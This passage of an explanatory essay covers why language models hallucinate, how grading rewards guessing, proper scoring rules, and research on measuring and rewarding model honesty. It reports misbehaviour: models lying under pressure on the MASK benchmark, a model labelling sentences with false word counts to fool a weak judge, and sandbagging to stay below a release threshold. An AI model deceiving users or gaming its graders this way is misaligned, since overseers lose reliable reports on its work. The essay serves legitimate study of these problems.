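| 0.5 | −17.8 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 | 0 |
| 3 | −209.8 | −46.4 | 0 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini. With a half-point penalty, GPT-5-mini scores higher, and with a full-point penalty, both score lower than a model that always says "I don't know". The answers don't determine which penalty to use.

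### Why pretrained models invent birthdays

Language models start guessing before anyone grades their answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, which were all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

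The explanation, which the 2026 version in *Nature* repeats, treats hallucination as a classification error. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are random errors, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

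error rate of the model's own output ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ is a correction for poor calibration.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. Ignoring leap years, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so the test error is 0.5. If δ is zero, the theorem implies that the model's output must be wrong at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

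The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each possible error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model produces any error it accepts with a probability above 1/E, more than twice that error's share of the test. If the model rejects valid statements, it gives them too little probability, and most of the missing probability has to go to errors.

The correction δ is the difference between how often the model's output and the training text contain statements above the threshold. Keeping δ small is a much weaker kind of calibration than matching stated confidence to accuracy. If the text rarely said "I don't know", a model that always said it would have a δ close to 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing, but the model would also predict the text very badly. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ isn't zero, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would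 lower the next-word loss, so training tends to remove the difference. A pretrained model could avoid these errors by predicting the text less well, but next-word training penalises that.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates that, for facts that follow no pattern, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

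This rests on an estimate that Alan Turing devised for events missing from a sample. If we hide one randomly chosen birthday mention from the training text, there is a 20% chance that nothing else in the text gives that person's birthday. The next person someone asks about is in much the same position, so there is about a 20% chance that the model has never seen the answer.

In the full theorem, the lower bound on the error rate is the share of facts seen once in training minus several terms, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, if 20% of birthdays are seen once, the bound is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million. Capitals of countries appear many times, so the bound doesn't force errors on them, and models rarely get them wrong.

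Some errors have other causes. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though publications tend to be mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They also assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, so the bound does not include the additional errors models make by imitating false claims, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

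The theorem covers only pretrained models that fit their text well, so it does not establish that hallucination is inherent in the statistical design of language models, which Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, takes to be OpenAI's message. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, which makes it worse at predicting text but more reliable on facts such as birthdays. Changing pretraining itself would be riskier. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper, says in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that developers could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong token, but that this might have undesirable side effects.

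### Grading that makes guessing pay

Later training often fails to teach models to decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has an expected score of 1/365. The usual reward for mathematics and code has the same form, so it directly encourages guessing.

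Benchmarks influence training indirectly, because developers choose models and training methods by their scores. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations don't cause hallucinations by themselves. But they examined ten influential ones and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench may favour bluffing, because its grading instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user, which probably includes "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations.

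One remedy is to choose a threshold t and make a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then a model with probability p of being right gains on average from answering only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, while answering with a 70% chance scores −0.2. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. An examiner can create the same incentive by giving t points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer.

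United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts* compares the proposed penalty to one used in earlier versions of the SAT, the American college entrance test. Those versions took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, so a blind guess earned nothing on average.

Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty for a wrong answer, as an exam paper would. They call this an open rubric. An invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented expansion of an acronym, so a model needs the stated penalty to determine how confident it should be before answering.

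For the *Nature* version they tried this on four leading models in February 2026. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and then declines if it judges that the two answers disagree. When the questions said nothing about scoring, this check lowered every model's accuracy but improved its score with a penalty of 1:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with a penalty of 1 | The same, with the check |
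|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. Even without the check, stating the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

Once the questions stated the rule, the check improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is less impressive because the researchers used a different procedure there, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

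### Do models follow the stated rule?

The four models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) argues that this alone doesn't show that a model is applying the rule. To apply it, a model must treat declining as an option, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold.

Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should make models decline more often, lowered the rate by less than one percentage point with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it. On up to 40% of the questions, one version made decisions that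 no consistent use of the rule could produce, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed the models a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They only had to compare that probability with the threshold, yet the threshold barely affected their choices. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037.

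One independent researcher obtained this result with small models, so it may not carry over to frontier models, which responded at least partly in the *Nature* experiment. But it does show that a large rise in "I don't know" answers on a benchmark could come entirely from the wording of the prompt.

A developer could instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct, adjusted that probability using questions with known answers, and used a program to withhold answers whose adjusted probability was below t. The model then doesn't need to understand the rule, but the adjustment has to suit the questions. When Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the results at a threshold of 0.75 were worse than those from just adding the "I abstain" line.

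### Scoring a stated probability

A threshold shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below one value. Asking the model to state its confidence gives more information, but the score has to reward the model for stating it accurately.

An obvious way to score confidence rewards a model for overstating it. Suppose a model states a confidence q and earns q points if its answer is right and 1 − q if it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is 0.7, its expected score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest at q = 1, so the model scores best by claiming certainty.

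The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a better score for weather forecasts in 1950. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and lower is better. If the real probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where q is the stated confidence and p is the probability that the answer is right. Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 or 0.9, and 0.30 for claiming certainty. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the actual probability gives the best expected score. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, much like the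 next-word loss.

A Brier score alone would be a bad reward for a model that also chooses the answer. If the model's stated confidence matches its probability p of being right, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is zero when the model is certain to be right, but also when it is certain to be wrong. A model could therefore answer every question with obvious nonsense, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score.

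### Correctness minus squared error

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding a point for a correct answer. At confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². When q is 0.9, those rewards are 0.99 and −0.81.

If the model states the real probability p that its answer is correct, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct and report its chances accurately. The expected reward is 0.81 for an answer with a 90% chance of being right, 0.25 for one with a 50% chance, and 0 for deliberate nonsense.

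The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work here. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while deliberate nonsense with a stated confidence of 0 would score 0. Nonsense would score higher whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving correctness more weight shrinks this range but never eliminates it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore treats the bounded Brier penalty as essential to the method.

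Damani and colleagues' reward is closely related to threshold grading. Suppose a model takes the test at every threshold t from 0 to 1 and answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t. It earns 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which is the earlier rule on a different scale. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one −q²/2, half of what the reward gives. Moon notes that proper scoring rules in general are mixtures of threshold scores. Choosing the Brier score means giving every threshold equal weight. A developer of medical software might want to weight high thresholds more heavily, which would produce a different proper score.

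Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets. Calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten bands by confidence:

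| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as it would if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer. The calibration reward removed nearly all of the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant first trained on written examples of reasoning about uncertainty was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

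A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model with 62.1% accuracy that always gave 62.1% as its confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.24. The trained model scored 0.21, which is only slightly better. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, it had higher confidence in the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. Some of that improvement may come from detecting missing paragraphs, which is easier than detecting gaps in its own memory. On the other tasks, the calibration error was still large, at 0.21.

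This reward also still encourages guessing, because p² is above zero for any answer that has a chance of being right. Under it, a random birthday with a stated confidence of 0.3% is a good response. That works for a program that can discard low-confidence answers, but less well for a reader who ignores the stated confidence. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues reject calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

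Training models to decide when to answer and when to decline has had mixed results. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the right decisions for two thresholds, and it didn't follow other thresholds consistently. When trained on four thresholds, the model answered less often as t rose, but it still failed a test that Moon had specified in advance. In one earlier study that Moon reviews, a single model that was told the penalty responded to it only weakly, while models trained separately for each penalty did well when penalties were high. Another found that reinforcement learning can end with a model that declines every question. The first table shows how this could happen. A model that starts with a negative score can improve immediately by always declining, but then it no longer produces any right answers to reward.

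### Why incoherent probabilities cost accuracy

Damani and colleagues also found that calibration training made a model less likely to give high confidence to contradictory answers when they sampled it several times. This is unsurprising, because proper scoring rules are mathematically connected to probabilistic coherence.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to a claim A and 0.6 to its negation. If A is true, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If A is false, the total is the same. Had they given 0.5 to each, the total would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. So the incoherent beliefs are less accurate than the coherent ones whether or not A is true.

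The reason is visible on a graph with confidence in A on one axis and confidence in not-A on the other. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coherent beliefs lie on the line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving to that nearest point brings you closer to both possible truths. In general, if the two confidences add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each lowers the total squared error by e²/2.

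Bruno de Finetti, who devised the betting test for coherence, proved the general result for squared error. Any set of probabilities that breaks the laws of probability has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case, and no coherent set has such an alternative. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce extended the argument to a wider class of accuracy measures and presented it as a reason to be coherent that doesn't depend on bets. He argued that someone who wants accurate beliefs should not hold beliefs that are certain to be less accurate than others she could have held.

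The argument depends on how one measures accuracy. If we add the plain errors without squaring them, 0.6 and 0.6 give a total error of 1.0 in either case, and so do 0.5 and 0.5, so the advantage disappears. Defenders can reply that plain error is a bad measure because it isn't proper. Someone who is 70% sure would minimise her expected error by claiming to be certain.

This correction is attractive for training because it needs no answer key. A program can replace probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.6 for not-A with 0.5 and 0.5 without knowing anything about A, and the result is guaranteed to be more accurate. No measure of mutual support has a similar guarantee. With many connected claims, however, finding the nearest coherent probabilities is NP-hard, because it is at least as hard as checking whether the original ones were coherent, which is already NP-hard.

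The gain is also small, and it comes only from moving to particular coherent beliefs. The pairs that beat 0.6 and 0.6 in both cases give A a probability between about 0.49 and 0.51, and moving to 0.5 and 0.5 guarantees an improvement of only 0.02. Someone who resolved the conflict by settling on 0.99 for A and 0.01 for not-A would also be coherent. Her squared error would be close to 0 if A were true, but 1.96 if A were false, nearly four times that of the person who contradicted himself.

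### The answer key and the price of an error

Every score in this section except the coherence correction needs an answer key, because only the outcome shows whether a confident believer is right. Brier could score weather forecasts because the answers came the next day. Checking a claim that a bridge is safe may take decades. If the answer key is wrong, a proper scoring rule rewards the model for giving the wrong answer with high confidence.

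A single confidence score is also ambiguous when an answer makes many claims. A confidence of 70% might mean that the whole answer has a 70% chance of being right, or that about 70% of its claims are. Halluhard, a test by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, uses conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, in which a typical answer makes many checkable claims. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On research questions, searching reduced the share of its references that were wrong or didn't exist from 38.6% to 7%, but the cited source still failed to support the claim in 29.5% of cases. Developers could score each claim separately, but the model chooses which claims to make. With a reward of p² per claim, an unnecessary but safe claim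 earns more than a useful diagnosis with an 80% chance of being right.

The scoring rule doesn't determine which questions matter, either. In SimpleQA, a question about when a Mexican general was vice president counts as one of 4,326, and a question about a drug dose would get the same weight in a test with the same format. Someone has to choose the weights and the threshold, and Kalai and colleagues point out that users rarely state a threshold. They also note that the direction of an error can matter: overstating a lift's capacity is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student to revise. A model that answers both users has to work out from the conversation how sure it needs to be, and to grade it on that, someone would first have to decide how bad each mistake would be.

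## Honesty in place of truth: rewarding a model for reporting what it believes

An answer key has to come from somebody who knows the answers. A reward for honesty would only compare what a model says with what it believes, so in principle a developer could use it even for questions that nobody can answer yet. It would reward the bridge inspector for a sincere mistake but not for a lie that happened to be true. The developer would give up any guarantee of truth in return for a target that looks easier to check, though whether it is easier depends on whether anyone can find out what a model believes.

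### Why an early proposal preferred truthfulness

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) concludes that honesty isn't enough by itself as a standard for AI systems. The paper calls a system undeluded if it believes only what is true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful. But a system with no beliefs that never says anything is also honest, undeluded and truthful, so a standard also needs some incentive to answer questions.

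They wanted rules that companies or governments could enforce, and an outside assessor can check whether a statement is true without knowing what the system believes. Honesty is harder to enforce, because a developer who wanted to deceive people could build a system so opaque that nobody could identify its beliefs. It may also be unclear whose beliefs count. If a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false, the company has arguably lied even though she hasn't, and the same could happen in a network of AI systems.

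Evans and colleagues' third objection matters most for training. If a developer rewards a false statement and enforces honesty, the model can meet both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. They call this strategic delusion. A drug company could train a chatbot on one-sided documents until it "believed" the drug had no side effects, and the chatbot would then pass any test of honesty.

Evans and colleagues propose banning "negligent suspected-falsehoods" rather than all false statements. A ban on all false statements would be unworkable because neither the assessors nor the system always know what is false. A statement is a suspected falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false, and it is negligent if an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. The assessor considers what information the system had and what current AI can do, but not why the system made the statement.

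If every available source gives 1873 as the birth year of a poet born in 1871, a model that repeats that date is wrong but not negligent. A model that confidently calls a bridge safe without any information about it is negligent, even if the bridge is safe. So this standard also measures how well the available evidence supports a statement, and someone has to decide how much support is enough.

Evans and colleagues suggest that one kind of institution could certify systems before release and another could rule on disputed statements afterwards. They worry that political interests might capture these bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda, or that an official view of the truth might become fixed, so that people could no longer correct it. They would therefore let AI systems propose unconventional theories, avoid tying rulings closely to precedent, and target only egregious untruths.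 These precautions are sensible, but the same bodies would have to apply them. American procurement rules have since given a version of this role to the federal agencies that buy language models.

### Asking with and without pressure

The best-known attempt to measure honesty separately from accuracy is a benchmark called MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages a different answer.

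Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers first give the model a human-written "pressure prompt", in which a false answer would serve some purpose. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure, including requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and to stand by an earlier lie. The researchers then ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions as a further check. Another language model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares the answers.

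Suppose a bridge failed its last inspection, and the pressure prompt asks for a reassuring press release:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Is the belief accurate? | Does it count as a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed | It failed | Yes | No |
| It failed | It passed | Yes | Yes |
| It failed | Evasive | Yes | No |
| It passed | It passed | No | No |
| It passed | It failed | No | Yes |
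| Inconsistent | It passed | No belief | No |

When Ren and colleagues published the benchmark in March 2025, the lying rates for ten leading models ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of the examples. None of the models they highlight was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time, because models also gave many evasive answers. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are not a guide to current systems.

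Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). The scoring could explain part of the second result. A model that answers inconsistently is scored as having "no belief", so it can't be counted as lying, and small models are inconsistent more often. Ren and colleagues also use a lying rate that leaves those examples out, which is fairer to large models.

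The benchmark doesn't test for an intention to deceive, so one could object that a model that writes a misleading press release on request is playing a part. Ren and colleagues chose realistic situations in which the output could mislead somebody, and avoided obvious fiction. They also asked GPT-4o, in a follow-up question designed to take it out of its role, whether its previous response had been truthful. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases where the model had been clearly honest or clearly lying. That suggests it could usually tell when its statement was false, even if it was playing a part. The automatic scoring is imperfect, and agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150.

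Two simple remedies helped somewhat. Instructing the models to be honest raised Llama-2-7B's honesty score by 12.2 points and Llama-2-13B's by 8.8. Training the models so that their activations more closely resembled those produced by an instruction to be honest added 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively.

A developer could also use the comparison itself as a reward, giving 1 point when the pressured answer matches the neutral one. In the table, the model could earn that point by saying "it failed" in both cases or "it passed" in both. Like other consistency rewards, this one doesn't distinguish consistent truth from consistent falsehood. Training might make the model more candid in the press release, or it might corrupt the neutral answer, which would be a small case of strategic delusion. A separate reward for accurate neutral answers would prevent this, but it would need an answer key. The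 model could also avoid lies by answering neutral questions inconsistently, so that it never had a "belief" to contradict.

### Confessions

Developers reward a model's main answer for many qualities, such as correctness, style and helpfulness, and these can outweigh honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately. After the model answers a user, it receives a further message requesting a "confession", a report on how well the answer followed the model's instructions. In this report, the model lists everything the answer should have done, assesses whether it did each thing, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

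A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a programming test can therefore keep its reward for passing and earn another for admitting that it cheated. OpenAI compares this to a confessional. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares it to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

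The judge that scores the confession can make mistakes, so the model could in theory learn to fool it too. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty should usually be easier than fooling the judge. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, so training favours the trick. If a false denial would fool the confession judge half the time, but an admission that points to the trick in the code would convince it 90% of the time, training will favour the admission. The admission is more likely to convince the judge because checking one specific fault is much easier than searching a whole program for faults that nobody has mentioned.

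OpenAI tested this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking and a judge that was bad at counting words. One prompt asked for a letter from a chef whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an 11-word first sentence and put similar labels after the others. These labels helped such answers get past the judge. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the main answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all its failures.

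On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this rate over all responses, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 40% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess about one violation in nine. The experiments were small, and OpenAI presents them as a proof of concept.

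Most missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake. This is to be expected when a model is rewarded for honesty, and it limits what confessions can do about hallucination. If a model has learned from its training text that the poet was born in 1873, it has nothing to confess when it gives that year. A confession might reveal that a model guessed, if some trace of the guessing is available to it when it writes the report.

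Barak and colleagues later analyzed a somewhat improved version of the training and found another kind of failure. Training made confessions more explicit on most tests, but confessions seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. The prompt warned that the developers wouldn't release a model that scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues regard these as borderline cases. Still, the judge has less evidence for checking a confession about motives than one about wrong answers, because only the answers are visible in the transcript.

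Training therefore favours an honest confession only if it convinces the judge more often than a dishonest one. If an admission would convince the judge 40% of the time and a denial 50%, the same reward would teach the model to deny. OpenAI presents it as an advantage that confession training doesn't need labels showing whether the model complied. But without those labels, the reward still measures what persuades a judge, and training favours honesty only where the evidence for an admission is easy to produce.

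Confessions also leave the original misbehaviour in place, since the model keeps whatever reward the trick earned. Penalising a model for the tricks it confesses to would remove its incentive to confess. Barak and colleagues note that the fixed format of the report may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. Some of these might show up in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In many of their preliminary tests, a monitor that read this reasoning did better than one that read the confession, although those tests weren't designed with confessions in mind.

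### Does a model have beliefs to report?

Rewarding a model for honesty makes little sense if it has no beliefs. Some researchers think a model can't have any, because all it does is predict sequences of words. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model gets the reward. Natural selection favored humans who had more descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things because this helped them survive and reproduce. A language model might similarly track truth because it helps to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as a hypothesis to test, and accept that models may have nothing worth calling a belief.

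The usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on language models. An economist can offer someone a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows and see which bet she takes, or pay her according to the Brier score of her forecasts. A language model can't receive the money, and the prospect of it may not affect the model's answers. Calibration training does reward a model according to a proper scoring rule, but the reward works by changing the model's parameters, so it is hard to tell whether a stated confidence reflects a belief the model already had or one that the training created.

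Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking inside the model for a representation of truth, an internal marker that sorts statements into true and false and that the model uses to generate text. They propose four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition by degrees, and the better it meets them overall, the more useful it is to speak of beliefs. Research on truth probes provides some evidence on all four.

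Accuracy requires the representation to be right about a good range of ordinary facts. Models do fairly well on this, at least for simple statements in ordinary wording. But a representation of what most people believe would also pass, so passing doesn't show that a probe has found the model's own view.

Coherence requires the representation to follow logic, for instance by not marking a statement and its negation as both true. This isn't sufficient either, since a feature that only records whether a question starts with the letter A can satisfy contrast-consistent search perfectly. Models also meet the coherence condition unevenly, since probes on their early layers can fail on negated statements. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed their checks for consistent belief more often, and they take this as evidence that beliefs are reasonable to study. But these checks test a model's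 answers, which could be consistent without any single internal representation behind them.

Uniformity means that the same representation works across subjects. Without it, we couldn't trust a probe tested on geography to detect what the model believes about medicine. Use means that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. Otherwise, the probe may have found a by-product that doesn't affect what the model says.

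The results of Ying and colleagues suggest that uniformity and use may be hard to satisfy together. Their general truth direction was fairly uniform across subjects, but shifting a model's activations along it didn't improve the model's answers, whereas shifting them along directions specific to one subject did. These results come from one method on one family of models, and another team did improve a model's answers by shifting its activations towards truth.

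So "belief" seems to fit some of what happens inside these models, mostly for simple facts. An honesty reward would be best defined for questions that developers can already answer. If a developer rewarded a model for agreeing with a probe, training could also change the activations that the probe reads, and the model's statements might then match the probe because the probe had stopped working.

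### Treating "someone wrote X" as evidence

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different kind of model, the Scientist AI, whose output would be its belief. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the mathematics of the idea. The model's central component, the Predictor, would receive a statement and return the probability that it is true. Bengio and his colleagues call the Predictor honest if this probability depends only on the system's starting assumptions and data, and not on the effect the answer might have, so an honest Predictor can still be wrong.

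Next-word training teaches a model to reproduce text such as "breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck". A Scientist AI would first convert its training text into two kinds of records. Direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements would become factual observations. Nearly everything else would become a record of which source said what, and when. For example, a claim about gravity from the Flat Earth Society's website would become the true statement that the society published it in 2025. The AI could record utterances that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", in the same way.

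The claim itself would be a hidden variable, something the data don't show directly but which helps to explain them. Whenever the Predictor deals with a record that someone wrote X, a second component, the Explainer, must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The Predictor must then give X a probability.

Suppose an inspector writes that a bridge is safe. She would write this 90% of the time if it were safe and 30% of the time if it weren't. If the probability that it is safe starts at 0.5, her report raises it to

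(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

If an advertising agency would call the bridge safe whether or not it was, its statement leaves the probability that the bridge is safe at 0.5. Whatever the source, the system is certain that somebody wrote "the bridge is safe", but the probability it gives to the bridge being safe depends on who wrote it. Further reports would count as they do for agreeing witnesses, except that the system would have to learn from its data how reliable the sources are and which of them copied. It could then explain thousands of web pages saying that broken mirrors bring bad luck as people repeating a superstition, without concluding that the superstition is true.

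Training on text alone can't ensure that the hidden variable means what its name suggests. In the same example, if the bridge has a 0.5 chance of being safe, the inspector will report that it is safe with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.6. Suppose the variable named "the bridge is safe" is instead true when the bridge is unsafe. The system would learn that inspectors write "safe" 30% of the time when the variable is true and 90% of the time when it is false. The predicted probability of the report would still be 0.6, so her reports can't reveal the reversal. Thagard's networks have the same symmetry.

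Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to expect the hidden variable to have the right meaning. The system uses the same words for a claim that somebody made, for the hidden variable and for direct observations. If some measurements record directly that a bridge carried its test load, a variable with the reversed meaning would fit them badly. The variable must also account for translations, paraphrases, contradictions and logical consequences of the claim. They argue that one consistent, ordinary meaning explains all this with the shortest description.

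This probably rules out a simple reversal, but it is harder to rule out that the variable comes to mean "well-informed people would accept X", which would also explain what people write in many languages and contexts. This is close to the human simulator, the reporter that predicts what a person would conclude. Bengio and colleagues reply that facts usually cause beliefs, so a model that includes the facts can explain both the beliefs and the measurements. That is a good reply where there are measurements, but where the data contain only people's statements, the two meanings could fit equally well. The appeal to compactness is also limited, since Krestnikov's small models generally didn't favour correct algebra over a false rule that was just as regular.

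Someone also has to decide what counts as a factual observation in this system, much as someone has to mark the observations in Thagard's method. The paper lists the earth orbiting the sun as an example of a verified fact, but elsewhere it treats written scientific theories as claims by their authors. The choice matters because the Predictor would take a factual observation as certain. By default most sources would count as claims, which limits the damage from a mistake but leaves fewer factual observations to pin down the meanings.

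Bengio and colleagues describe their assumptions about meaning as premises that need testing. They say the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the system may hold information that it can't express in statements. They want the Predictor to be uncertain, or the surrounding software to withhold an answer, when the evidence for a variable's meaning is weak. They don't promise convergence on the truth for moral claims. Their accuracy results also assume that enough computation brings the Predictor close to the ideal probabilities, which nobody can calculate exactly for a system of this size.

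The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves empirical validation to future work. It sets requirements for converting text into the two kinds of record but gives no finished method. It suggests that researchers could check whether the Predictor distinguishes "X" from "someone wrote X", whether its probability for X survives paraphrase and translation, and whether it gives sensible answers on subjects where its data consist almost entirely of people's claims. Bengio and colleagues don't plan to build the Predictor from an existing language model, but they suggest that retraining one on records of this kind could provide early evidence.
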